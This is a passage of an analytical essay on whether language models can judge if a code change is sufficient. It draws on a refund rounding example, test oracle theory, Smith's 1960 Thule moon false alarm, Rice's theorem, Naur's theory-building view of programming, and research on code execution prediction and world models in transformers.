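# Can language models judge whether a code change is sufficient?

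## The argument, and three standards for a sufficient change

Large language models continue text, and because computer code is text, they can write code. Some engineers accept that these models write code well but deny that a model can tell whether its code is good enough. They argue that judging a change to a program requires understanding the program, what people want from it and the world it runs in. Since a language model doesn't fully understand any of these, they conclude that people must still do much of the work of making software. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "good enough" means, which in turn depends on how programs change in practice.

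### From patch to merge

A code change, or patch, is a set of edits to a program that fixes a fault or adds a feature. Most projects keep one shared copy of the code, and a patch joins that copy only after some checking. Part of the checking is automatic. A test is a small piece of code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the tester specified as correct. The other part is review, in which someone other than the author reads the patch.

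Many projects keep their code on GitHub, where the author submits a patch as a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge changes into a project. The pull request's page shows the edits, the discussion and the results of any automated tests. Merging a patch means accepting it into the shared code, and a maintainer is someone with the authority to merge or reject it.

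Google says a code change needs three approvals. One engineer must agree that the code does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the code must agree that it belongs there, and someone with a qualification in the programming language must approve the style. Usually one person gives all three. Google values review more for keeping the code understandable to other people as it grows than for checking correctness. It encourages reviewers to approve a change that improves the code, even if they can imagine a better one.

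A language model on its own can play only a small part in this. It only receives and returns text. As the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* (2026), it also keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software must resend the whole conversation each time. Someone who asks a bare model whether a function is right gets a prediction based only on reading the code.

A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits. The harness gives the model a list of available tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs a command. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* summarizes this as "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A crude version takes a few dozen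 lines of code. An agent can run a program, read the error and try again instead of guessing what the program will do. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) notes that an agent can also set up experiments.

### One missing cent

Suppose an online shop sells three items together for $10.00, and the customer returns all three. The shop's program splits the price evenly and rounds to the nearest cent, so it refunds $3.33 per item, or $9.99 in total. The customer complains about the missing cent. A maintainer writes a slightly careless test for the complaint that checks only that the refund is at least the amount paid. The maintainer then receives two patches.

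Patch A rounds each item up to $3.34. The total is now $10.02, the test passes, and the shop gives away two cents on every such order. Patch B leaves two items at $3.33 and adds the spare cent to the last one, for a total of exactly $10.00, which is what the shop wanted. But the shop also sends every refund to an accounting system that records each item at $3.33 and rejects a refund line for any other amount, so it rejects Patch B's $3.34 line.

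We could judge whether Patch B is sufficient by any of three standards. A patch *passes the checks* if the tests and other automatic checks succeed. It *meets the requirement* if the program then does what people want, whether or not anyone has written that down. It *works in use* if it does its job with the program's actual users, data and machines, and with the other systems the program interacts with.

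| Version | Refund per item | Total | Passes the checks | Meets the requirement | Works in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 9.99 | no | no | no |
| Patch A | 3.34, 3.34, 3.34 | 10.02 | yes | no | no |
| Patch B | 3.33, 3.33, 3.34 | 10.00 | yes | yes | no |

Google's concern about whether colleagues can understand the code also applies here, because if a program's owners want code they can maintain, that is one of their requirements.

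Requirements engineering, the study of what software is for, has long dealt with gaps like the one between Patch B and a working refund. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, located requirements in the environment, outside the machine. A specification gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, connected the two through "domain properties", facts about the world that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. If one of these properties is misunderstood, a program can satisfy its specification and still fail. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens to a valid password. It keeps strangers out of an office, but it fails in a care home where residents share their passwords because they can't remember them.

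For the refund, the specification might be "the lines add up to the amount paid", which Patch B satisfies. The missed domain property is the accounting system's rule, which nobody could find by studying the refund code.

### Where a test gets its right answer

A *test oracle* is whatever a tester uses to determine the right output for a given input. In the refund case, the input is the returned order and the oracle is the condition "at least the amount paid". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) formalises the idea using D, the oracle a tester actually has, and G, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*) for every observed behaviour *a*, meaning that everything it accepts is right. It is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*) for every *a*, meaning that it accepts everything that is right.

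If "right" means that the customer gets back exactly what they paid, the careless test is complete, because it accepts every correct refund, but unsound, because it also accepts $10.02. Changing "at least" to "exactly" makes the test catch Patch A, but it still accepts Patch B. So if "right" means that the refund works in use, the stricter test is also unsound, and checking the total more strictly won't help. Barr and colleagues grant that nobody can know the ideal oracle G outside trivial cases, and that the last resort is a person, who may know of expectations that aren't written down.

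An oracle can also be wrong by treating the fault as correct behavior. If an agent had generated a test from the old code before anyone complained, the test would have recorded $9.99 as the correct refund. It would pass as long as the fault remained, and it would fail on Patch B.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted faults in 145 merged pull requests from three Python libraries, kept the faults that the projects' own tests had missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write tests for the changed code. Depending on the library, 8 to 17 percent of the tests enforced the planted fault, and only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed it. The setup makes that result more likely, because the model never saw the correct code and had up to six turns to revise each test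 until it passed on the faulty version, but many test-writing tools work this way.

Ma and Eisty (2026) tried the reverse in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*. For each of ten real bugs in a Java library, they gave five models a plain-language requirement and no source code. Four of the five wrote oracles that agreed better with the requirement than with the program's behaviour. DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, averaged 89 percent accuracy against the requirement and 86 percent against the program. A three-point gap on ten bugs, with models well behind the current ones, is weak evidence. Still, both studies fit the simple explanation that a test's author decides what counts as correct from whatever they were looking at.

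### Irwin's loop

In August 2025 Conrad Irwin published *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software* on the blog of Zed, a company that makes a code editor. Irwin had spent a lot of time interviewing software engineers, and the essay starts from what the good ones do. They go round a loop:

1. Build a mental model of the requirements.
2. Write code that, with luck, meets them.
3. Build a mental model of what the code actually does.
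4. Find the differences, and change the code or the requirements.

The judging happens in the last step. An engineer reviewing Patch A expects the customer to get $10.00 back, works out that the code returns $10.02, and notices the mismatch. The engineer must then decide whether the code or the requirement is wrong, and sometimes it is the requirement.

Irwin grants that language models can write code, write and run tests, and fix a problem once someone points it out, but argues that they can't keep the two mental models clear enough to compare. They assume that their own code works. When a test fails, they guess whether to fix the code or the test, and when they get stuck they may delete everything and start again. People, by contrast, can set the whole problem aside, deal with one detail, and come back to where they were.

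Irwin names three weaknesses behind this. Models are bad at noticing that relevant context is missing, they give too much weight to whatever came last in their input, and they invent details. Of these, missing context matters most for the refund: a model that sees only the refund code has to suspect that something like an accounting system exists before it can go looking. The web designer Jim Nielsen, in *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It'll Fix Everything*, drew a related contrast from the essay. People solve a problem by simplifying their mental model, while users of language models keep adding context until a solution comes out. (Nielsen admits that the comparison may be a false equivalence.)

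The essay's title makes a stronger claim than its text. Irwin writes that better models will "Perhaps??" change things, though probably only if developers change how they build and optimise them. He calls the weaknesses "hopefully not insurmountable", limits the failure to understand to software "beyond a certain complexity", and says the engineer is in charge "at least for now". Irwin offers no measurements, so the essay is an experienced engineer's report on the agents of mid-2025, and agents soon changed. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

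Two later essays develop the argument in different directions. *The Additive–Transformative Gap* (Jh Evans, 2026) concentrates on the program. Evans argues that a system that extends patterns can add new code, because the addition is self-contained. Altering an existing system requires knowing what depends on what, which conditions must always hold, and how stored data came to be as it is. Evans writes that models "predict tokens, not consequences" and so cannot do this safely. The distinction is useful, since Patch B fails because of a dependency. Evans's evidence is much weaker. It comes from agent work that companies published in 2023 and 2024, and Evans allows that agents manage parts of the job only in demonstrations on code tens of lines long. This picture of agents was badly out of date when the essay appeared in May 2026.

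In *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026), Lin focuses on the requirement, using ideas from information theory. A request such as "build me a login page" fits an enormous number of pages, and specifying a blue button still leaves many shades of blue. A model fills the gaps with whatever is statistically likely. When that choice is wrong, somebody has to supply the missing information in a prompt, tests or code.

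The shop example is a small case of the same problem. "Refund the missing cent" does not specify which of three items should get the cent, and choosing one requires log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information missing from the request. This is hard to dispute, but it is equally true for a human contractor given the same request, who would ask or go and look. Lin's argument also depends on the claim that language models are poor at discovering requirements in the real world, which information theory can neither support nor refute.

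### The premises, and where they can give way

Put in its strongest form, the argument runs as follows. ("Model" in the first three lines means a representation from which one can predict what will happen, as when an engineer foresees that a patch will refund $10.02.)

1. To judge whether a change is sufficient, one needs a model of the program, of the requirement and of the surroundings.
2. That model must be complete.
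3. Language models lack such a model.
4. So language models cannot judge whether a change is sufficient.
5. So people must judge.

Lines 1 and 2 are conceptual claims about what judging is, so no benchmark score could settle them. Line 3 is empirical, and whether it is true may change from one year's models to the next. Line 4 follows from lines 1 to 3. Line 5 follows from line 4 only with another empirical premise, usually unstated, that people have what language models lack or at least judge better than models even without it.

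Irwin commits to less than this, asking for "clear" mental models but never complete ones, and says little about the surroundings. Patch B is the best reason to demand completeness. The patch was otherwise right but failed because of one unknown fact about one other system, and nobody can tell beforehand which unknown fact will matter.

Even so, completeness seems too much to ask. Easterbrook holds that every description of a problem leaves something out, and that analysis can reduce but never eliminate the risk from missed requirements. *After forty years still no silver bullet* (2026) quotes Fred Brooks making a similar point forty years ago, that customers cannot specify a program completely in advance, even with engineers' help. A reviewer of the refund patch needs to know the accounting system's rule but doesn't need to know about the login page. A defender can answer that knowing what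 a change touches already takes some grasp of the whole, and that seems right to me, for engineers of any large system too. But that grasp can be partial, and if completeness isn't required, line 4 no longer follows cleanly from line 3.

Language models may also understand more of what is needed than line 3 implies. Researchers have tested what models represent about running programs. And an agent can return to the files whenever it needs to, so it does not have to take in an entire system at once.

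A different reply is that line 1 may be wrong, because good checks could replace a model. The stricter refund test catches Patch A without requiring any understanding from anyone when it runs, and a trial run against a copy of the accounting system would catch Patch B. The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quoted in August 2026, thinks that AI can produce highly complex software and keep refining it until it works, given a verification system and proper direction. Willison wrote the same month that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change.

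Alperen Keles disagrees, arguing that people can't hand verification over and can only move it up a layer. An agent may write the tests, but the tests mean nothing until a person has checked them against what that person intended. Keles expects language models to succeed wherever a perfect oracle exists, as in a game with a clear win or loss, but thinks almost no useful software has one. Both sides accept that checks can handle most of the verification. They disagree only about who or what can notice that a check is missing, as when someone had to think of the accounting system in the shop example.

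Patch B's author isn't identified in the story, and could easily have been a competent engineer. Google says code review is no panacea and treats it as one defence among several. If judging required a complete model, human reviewers would fail too, and it would follow that nobody can judge a patch, though maintainers do it every day. A defender of the argument therefore has to set a lower standard and show that people meet it where language models don't, which requires data on both. Doubts about people also long predate language models. In the 1980s, Peter Naur wrote about what programmers know of their programs, and Brian Cantwell Smith wrote about what no model of the world can contain.

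## A false missile warning and a compiler handed to a new team

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a Soviet missile attack. Its radars had picked up the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) used the story to argue that a program can be mathematically proved correct and still not do what its makers intended.

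Thule was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, and it had begun initial operation only four days before. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, describes four huge radars that each swept two flat fans of radio pulses across the northern sky, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A computer could use the echoes to estimate an object's path and where it would land. The moon rose through the lower fan and, about 20 minutes later, the upper one. At the command centre of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs, the alarm went to level five, the highest at the time.

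The radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, so a missile's echo would come back within about three hundredths of a second. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. But a radar that keeps sending pulses can mistake a late echo of one pulse for a prompt echo of a later one. Engineers soon added a filter called the "Moon Gater", which changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half, according to *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a Thule technician. Presumably the receiver had usually moved to another frequency by the time the moon's echo arrived.

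Accounts of the alarm differ. Smith, relying on newspaper stories, credits common sense, since the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Ray says NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer never predicted any impacts. Time describes "a frantic flap" spreading over the continent. McManus says the doors of Cheyenne Mountain were locked for hours, though Ray puts the command centre of that period in a windowless building at Ent Air Force Base. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes the conflict between calm and panicked versions, and repeats a claim that the system was 99.9 percent certain of an attack, a figure Ray doesn't mention. The calm version has the better sources. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a once-secret government study, also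 reports that people quickly understood the warning to be false.

Wright adds that nobody had considered the problem during design. But according to Ray, the Air Force's 1957 requirement already called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. So the planners had considered some harmless things in the sky, but not the moon. The radars later raised false alarms over passing vehicles, signal generators that technicians used for maintenance, and satellites and their fragments. Engineers fixed each problem after it appeared.

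### Program, model and world

Smith's diagnosis depends on distinguishing the world, the model and the program, which are easy to confuse. The world is whatever is actually there, including the moon. The model is the designers' simplified picture of the world. The program is a set of instructions written in the model's terms. Smith's everyday example is a traffic light that detects vehicles by the metal in them. Cyclists have trouble with such lights because a bicycle contains too little iron to fit the designers' model of traffic.

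Designers also write the specification in the model's terms. It describes what the program should achieve, and the program sets out how. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification, but both rest on the same model. If the designers left the moon out of that model, it appears in neither the program nor the specification, and the proof still succeeds. Smith thought "correctness" was a misleading, even immoral, name for this and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

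A proof that a program meets its specification can miss simple mistakes in the specification itself. Suppose a programmer wants to factor a number C and writes the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". The programmer proves that the program satisfies it, types in 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. Even with that condition added, the program might return −1 and −14. Smith grants that trying to write a proof often exposes mistakes like these, because it forces people to spell out their assumptions.

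The moon's omission is harder to catch, because even a careful reading of the two texts would not reveal it. Likewise, a proof that Patch B's refund lines add up would not reveal the accounting system's rule. Testing against a simulation may not help either, because its writer also works from a model. If the patch's author builds a mock accounting system without knowing the real one's rule, the mock will accept $3.34. Only the real system, or a faithful copy of it, can provide the missing fact.

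Smith uses a refrigerator to show why even a more careful specification would have left things out. The reader is asked to write a specification so strict that any refrigerator meeting it would be acceptable. It should hold between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts, and so on. It also shouldn't fling projectiles when someone opens the door, though nobody would think to write that down, and a customer who unplugs it shouldn't be able to complain about the temperature. People who write contracts rely on common sense to fill such gaps, and Smith remarks that the programs of 1985 had no common sense.

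The computer scientist Peter Ladkin thought Smith had claimed too much. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) argues that some programs have no troublesome gap between model and world, because their subject is mathematics. If a program must find the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, people can establish exactly what it should do, and a proof can then show that it will do it, barring hardware failures. Ladkin also borrows George Berkeley's objection to John Locke. If designers could reach the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model fitted it. Since they sometimes can tell, they must have some more direct access to the world, and they can sometimes put what they learn that way directly into the specification.

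This is a good reply to Smith's more sweeping remarks, but it doesn't solve the problem with the radar. Ladkin accepts that requirements are the weak point, and that it may be impossible to establish precisely that something like a missile-warning system matches what its users intend. Most commercial software, including software for refunds, is more like the radar than the divisor program. Paulson (2025) is less worried about the gap, arguing in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that nobody can show a model of the real world is right, but it can still be accurate enough to use, as Newton's laws were for landing people on the moon.

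Smith says that none of this favours people over machines. People also have to think with partial models, because someone who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. Smith is as uneasy about a person deciding within seconds whether to launch missiles as about a computer doing it. We expect people to be reliable rather than "correct" in general, and we come to trust them through experience. Smith thinks we mostly come to trust programs in the same way, after they have worked in their real setting for a good while. Smith judged the artificial intelligence of 1985 to be hopelessly far from human responsibility, but declined to argue that machines could never have it.

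So Smith's essay contradicts one premise of the argument against language models, that judging requires a complete model, even though it looks like support for that argument. People at NORAD judged the alarm correctly without needing to know that the moon had caused it. They had evidence that didn't fit an attack: the computer had predicted no impacts, and, if Smith's account is right, Khrushchev was in New York. Their incomplete model was enough because they could check it against other evidence.

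### What Rice's theorem rules out

Smith's limit concerns how well a model fits the world. Another limit applies to predicting what a program will do, even when its full text is available and the outside world is ignored. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every program, a non-trivial question about the program's behaviour. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Behaviour means what a program does when it runs, so a question about how many lines it has doesn't count.

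No checker can correctly decide, for every refund program, whether the program refunds the exact amount. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a refund program that first runs the checker on the program's own text, then refunds two cents too much if the checker answers "exact" and the exact amount if it answers "not exact". Either answer would be wrong, and a checker that never answered would also have failed to decide.

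It is tempting to conclude that a machine can't judge code. But the prankster's program defeats only the checker it was built around. A different checker could work out what that program does, and so could a person, although each checker will have some other program on which it fails. To turn the theorem against machines alone, one would have to show that people can answer correctly about every program. They can't, as far as anyone knows. Mathematicians have spent decades unable to say whether certain programs a few lines long always stop. (Strictly, the theorem covers procedures that a computer could carry out, and philosophers disagree about whether human judgement is one. That disagreement gives no reason to think that human judgement never fails.)

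Nor does the theorem stop anyone from judging a particular program. Take Patch B, and suppose it handles every order as it handled the three items. Let the customer have paid *T* cents for *n* items. Let *q* be *T*/*n* rounded down, and let *r* = *T* − *nq* be the spare cents. The patch refunds *q* for each of the first *n* − 1 items and *q* + *r* for the last. The total is

(*n* − 1)*q* + *q* + *r* = *nq* + *r* = *T*.

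With *T* = 1000 and *n* = 3, *q* is 333 and *r* is 1, which gives the same $10.00 as before. This calculation covers every order the shop will take.

Unlike the imaginary checker, a reviewer can also answer "I can't tell" and send the patch back. Maintainers don't have to decide about every possible program. They can insist on code they can check, and they would reject the prankster's patch on sight. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an April 2026 essay sceptical of language models, mentions Rice's theorem as one of the fixed limits of computer science and adds that "we still write software nonetheless".

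### What the compiler's first team knew

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gives the argument better support in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), with the case of a compiler, a program that translates code from a programming language into instructions a machine can run. One team, group A, had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract, group B received the annotated code, full documentation, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

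While designing the extensions, group B sent its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, group A found that the plans ignored facilities already built into the compiler, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Group B had instead proposed additions on top of the existing structure that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions that fitted the structure.

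The handover to group B produced a working compiler. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took it over without any guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur concludes that group A had something the documents didn't convey, which he calls a *theory*, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with, and why each piece is as it is. The programmer can also see how a requested change resembles things the program already does, and so where it belongs, which is what group B's proposals got wrong.

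This matters for judging patches because, as Naur points out, there are usually many ways to make a change that produce the right behaviour. Some extend the design naturally and others don't fit it. Tests of the program's output can miss this difference, which shows up years later, when nobody can change the program safely. If the owners want a program they can keep changing, a patch that passes every check but wrecks the design doesn't meet their requirements.

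Naur argues that better documents from group A would not have been enough, because seeing where a change belongs depends on recognising similarities that nobody can reduce to rules. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration, but also sees that the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognises further cases when they turn up. Naur compares this to recognising a face, a tune or the taste of a wine. Adding more rules doesn't help, because people would need rules for applying those rules, and so on forever.

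Naur concludes from this that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He qualifies this by saying that new programmers will rarely start with no knowledge of the old theory. But he still usually advises throwing the old code away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

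### Where Naur's argument is strong

Faces are an awkward illustration today, because computers have learned to recognise them from examples without anyone writing down the criteria. Naur may well be right that programmers' knowledge can't be put into rules, but a machine might still be able to acquire it. Language models also learn from examples, including an enormous amount of code. Experiments are needed to find out whether they learn enough to see where a change belongs in a particular program.

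Naur's evidence is also weaker than the essay's influence might suggest. Besides the compiler, Naur describes an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Programmers who had worked on it since its design diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and the annotated code, while others who had the documentation and training regularly got stuck. Both stories come from Naur's own experience or from people directly involved, and neither includes any counts. Naur criticises advocates of programming methods for having no controlled experiments, but offers none for the theory-building view. Many programmers still find that view convincing. Pansari (2026), in *Retrospective*, suggests that the essay is even more useful now that scattered groups work on increasingly complex code.

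Naur also asks for too much at one point, claiming that the decision that some part of the world is relevant to a program "can only be made by someone who understands the whole world". If that were literally true, nobody could make that decision, for the reasons Smith gives. Even Group A, which understood one compiler very well, didn't understand the whole world.

The more defensible claim is that the repository, the project's store of code and its history, lacks some of what a reviewer needs. This can happen in two ways. The refund code lacks a fact, the accounting system's rule, while Group B had the relevant facts in its documents but didn't see that they mattered.

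A recent case resembles group B's. The internet company Cloudflare used language models to rebuild Next.js, a widely used framework for making websites. Agents reviewed the patches and other agents responded to the reviews, apparently with some human review as well. According to *Let's talk about LLMs*, the first public release had numerous security problems. Next.js had a test for what happens when a certain kind of file, which can hold security checks, lacks a part it needs. The rebuild left that test out because other tests already seemed to cover the feature. Anyone could read the test in the original project, but the rebuild was done without a sense of why someone had written it, which is the kind of understanding Naur calls a theory. People also took part in the rebuild, so the omission can't be attributed to the models alone.

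### What an agent can recover

One way a coding agent can make up for what it wasn't told is to read the project's history, which often records why people made each change and what reviewers said about it. An agent can read far more of this than a new engineer would. But group B also had plenty of written design discussion, and it didn't help enough. Reading more helps an agent find a fact that is written down somewhere obscure, but it is less help in seeing which fact matters.

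Experiments seem the better reply. Naur thought newcomers acquire a theory mainly by doing the work under supervision, much as people learn a musical instrument, and an agent can at least do the work. A trial refund sent to a copy of the accounting system would reveal the $3.33 rule, but not why the rule exists or whether the accountants would be happy to drop it.

The agent has to ask someone for that. Naur could hardly object, since personal advice saved group B's design. But this reply concedes something to the argument, because it works only while someone still holds the theory. If everyone who knew the program has left, a new human team has nobody to ask either and starts from the same code and documents as the agent. Naur's distinction is therefore between those who have worked with a program's makers and those who haven't, and a newly hired engineer starts in the same position as a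 language model.

The engineer can cross that line by staying, because after a year of working beside colleagues, a person remembers a great deal that nobody wrote down. A language model retains nothing between calls, but an agent can keep notes for later sessions, including notes on why it rejected a design. Naur would probably say these notes have the same defects as any other document. But they only need to help the agent, which can also read the code and run experiments, rebuild enough of the theory to judge the next patch.

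Conrad Irwin's complaint that models don't notice missing context applies to all of these replies, since an agent that doesn't notice a gap won't search, experiment or ask. But group B didn't notice its mistakes either, and thought its designs were good. Group A caught them because group B submitted its plans for review whether or not it had doubts. A project can require the same of an agent, provided that a reviewer still knows the program as well as group A did.

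## What language models know about how programs and environments behave

Group A caught group B's mistakes because it could foresee how those mistakes would affect the compiler. The argument against language models is that they can't foresee such effects, because they only continue text and have no model of the reality it describes.

"Model of reality" is a loose phrase. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that even a rule for choosing actions could be said to contain one implicitly. Three abilities matter for judging patches, and a system could have one without the others. It might predict what code will do when it runs. Its internal states might track the current condition of whatever it is dealing with. Or it might discover by experiment how something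 unfamiliar works and write down the rules in a form it can check.

### Predicting what code will do

Most language models learn about code mainly by reading it. In September 2025 a team at Meta released Code World Model (CWM), a language model that also learned from records of code running. Their report, *CWM* (2025), argues that mastering code requires knowing what it does as well as what it looks like.

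To make such a record, or trace, the team ran a Python program and saved its local variables, the values a function is working with, after every line. Suppose the shop's programmer wrote Patch B like this, where `//` divides and rounds down:

```python
def refund(paid, n):
    q = paid // n
    r = paid - n * q
    lines = [q] * (n - 1)
    lines.append(q + r)
    return lines
```

For three items that cost 1000 cents, the trace would go as follows.

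| Line that runs | What changes |
|---|---|
| `def refund(paid, n)` | paid = 1000, n = 3 |
| `q = paid // n` | q = 333 |
| `r = paid - n * q` | r = 1 |
| `lines = [q] * (n - 1)` | lines = [333, 333] |
| `lines.append(q + r)` | lines = [333, 333, 334] |
| `return lines` | the function returns [333, 333, 334] |

CWM learned to predict each step of a program's execution trace from its code, that is, which line runs next and what the variables hold afterwards. The traces came from more than 120 million functions, as well as contest solutions and the tests of real projects. CWM also trained on 3 million records of an agent typing commands to work on real projects, and learned to predict both the agent's commands and the computer's output.

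The CruxEval benchmark tests whether a model can predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. CWM got 94.3 percent right when it could reason in words first, 87.7 percent when it wrote out a full trace, and 66.6 percent when it had to answer immediately. Its accuracy therefore depends a good deal on working through the steps.

The team also tested whether CWM could tell if a program ever stops. They expected this to be hard, because no procedure can decide it for every program. On 230 programs, half of which could run forever, CWM was right about 94 percent of the time with reasoning, and so was Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model of the same size. (Without reasoning, CWM did worse than if it had always answered "it stops".)

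Better prediction didn't lead to better repairs in a comparison of smaller models. Adding traces to the training data raised the CruxEval score from 44.6 to 73.9 percent, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real bugs and tests them, went from 18.6 to 18.4 percent. A likely explanation is that an agent on SWE-bench can run the code, so it has less need to predict the code's behaviour, and that a model this small fails for other reasons first. Knowing what code does could still help in fixing it.

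These are all modest models from 2025, and the leading models are now much stronger. One sign of this is their progress on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out the core logic of a compiled program without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that its September 2026 model solved 88.0 percent of these tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This task differs from predicting a single output, but a system would be unlikely to do it well with no grasp of what programs do.

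According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), CWM's traces can't jump ahead to a later line, run backwards or predict a function's inputs. Engineers often need to work backwards, for instance from a refund of $9.99 to its cause. More importantly for Patch B, Meta's team excluded global variables and all effects outside the program from the traces. The trace above ends with a correct list of refunds but doesn't include the accounting system, which will reject the last one.

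Even a perfect predictor would need to know what the rest of the program contains. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues) gives an example in C. A function saves the address of a list of numbers, fills the record that refers to the list with zeros, and returns the list's first number. If the record contains the list, the function always returns zero. If the record contains only the list's address, the list survives and the function can return any number. The function's code is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which case applies without seeing how the record is defined elsewhere in the program.

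Liu and colleagues propose judging a claim about partial code relative to the ways of completing the code that we are willing to allow. They apply this to an AI-generated security report about curl, a widely used data transfer tool. The report warned that one line could copy too much text into a small space. The code just above that line checks the text's length, so the fault can occur only if another function supplies malformed text or reports its length wrongly. The function in curl does neither, so the report was wrong, though it would have been right about a program that combined the same lines with a faulty function.

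Similarly, whether "This refund will go through" is true depends on the accounting system. A person or agent who reads only the refund code has to assume something about the rest of the system.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

A system can also make correct predictions without keeping track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are so rarely full. A high rate of legal moves is therefore little evidence that a program keeps track of the board.

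Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned pickup and drop-off points into routes written as lists of compass directions. Using only these routes, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next turn. Some networks were trained on shortest paths, some on shortest paths with added noise, and others on random wandering. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path on 97 percent of new trips.

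Vafa and colleagues then checked whether these answers were consistent. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be valid for both. The random-walk network's answers met this test in only about half of cases, and the other two networks' answers in a tenth or fewer. The map implied by the random-walk network's routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To see whether occasional mistakes could explain this, the team added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network had no coherent map.

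This mattered when the team forced detours by replacing some turns with random legal ones. Replacing an average of one turn in a hundred cut the shortest-path network's share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent, and replacing half left it with none. The random-walk network still produced 97 percent valid routes with half the turns replaced, and 74 percent with three-quarters replaced.

The same team gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about what could follow.

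A follow-up concerned planets. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Isaac Newton found the law behind the motion, which also answers questions Kepler never asked. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

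*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the search returned *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part, and for other samples it returned other nonsense. The network had learned to extend orbits without learning anything that carried over to forces.

If language models treat code as this network treated orbits, they could do well on familiar programs and fail on a slightly different question about the same program. That is a serious possibility, but these networks were small and each was trained on one kind of sequence. Later work has also changed what we know about the taxi networks.

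Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) and found a good map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal activity over the times the taxi was there. Using these averages on new rides, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the activity pattern for the taxi's actual intersection, partway through a trip, with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the turn that was right for the new intersection in 93 percent of 200 trials, compared with none without the replacement.

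The network fails because it loses track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When a trip is already long and the destination is still far away, a situation that almost never occurred in training, the pattern for the correct intersection weakens and another can replace it. These errors aren't random, which is presumably why the 2024 comparison with random errors was misleading. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

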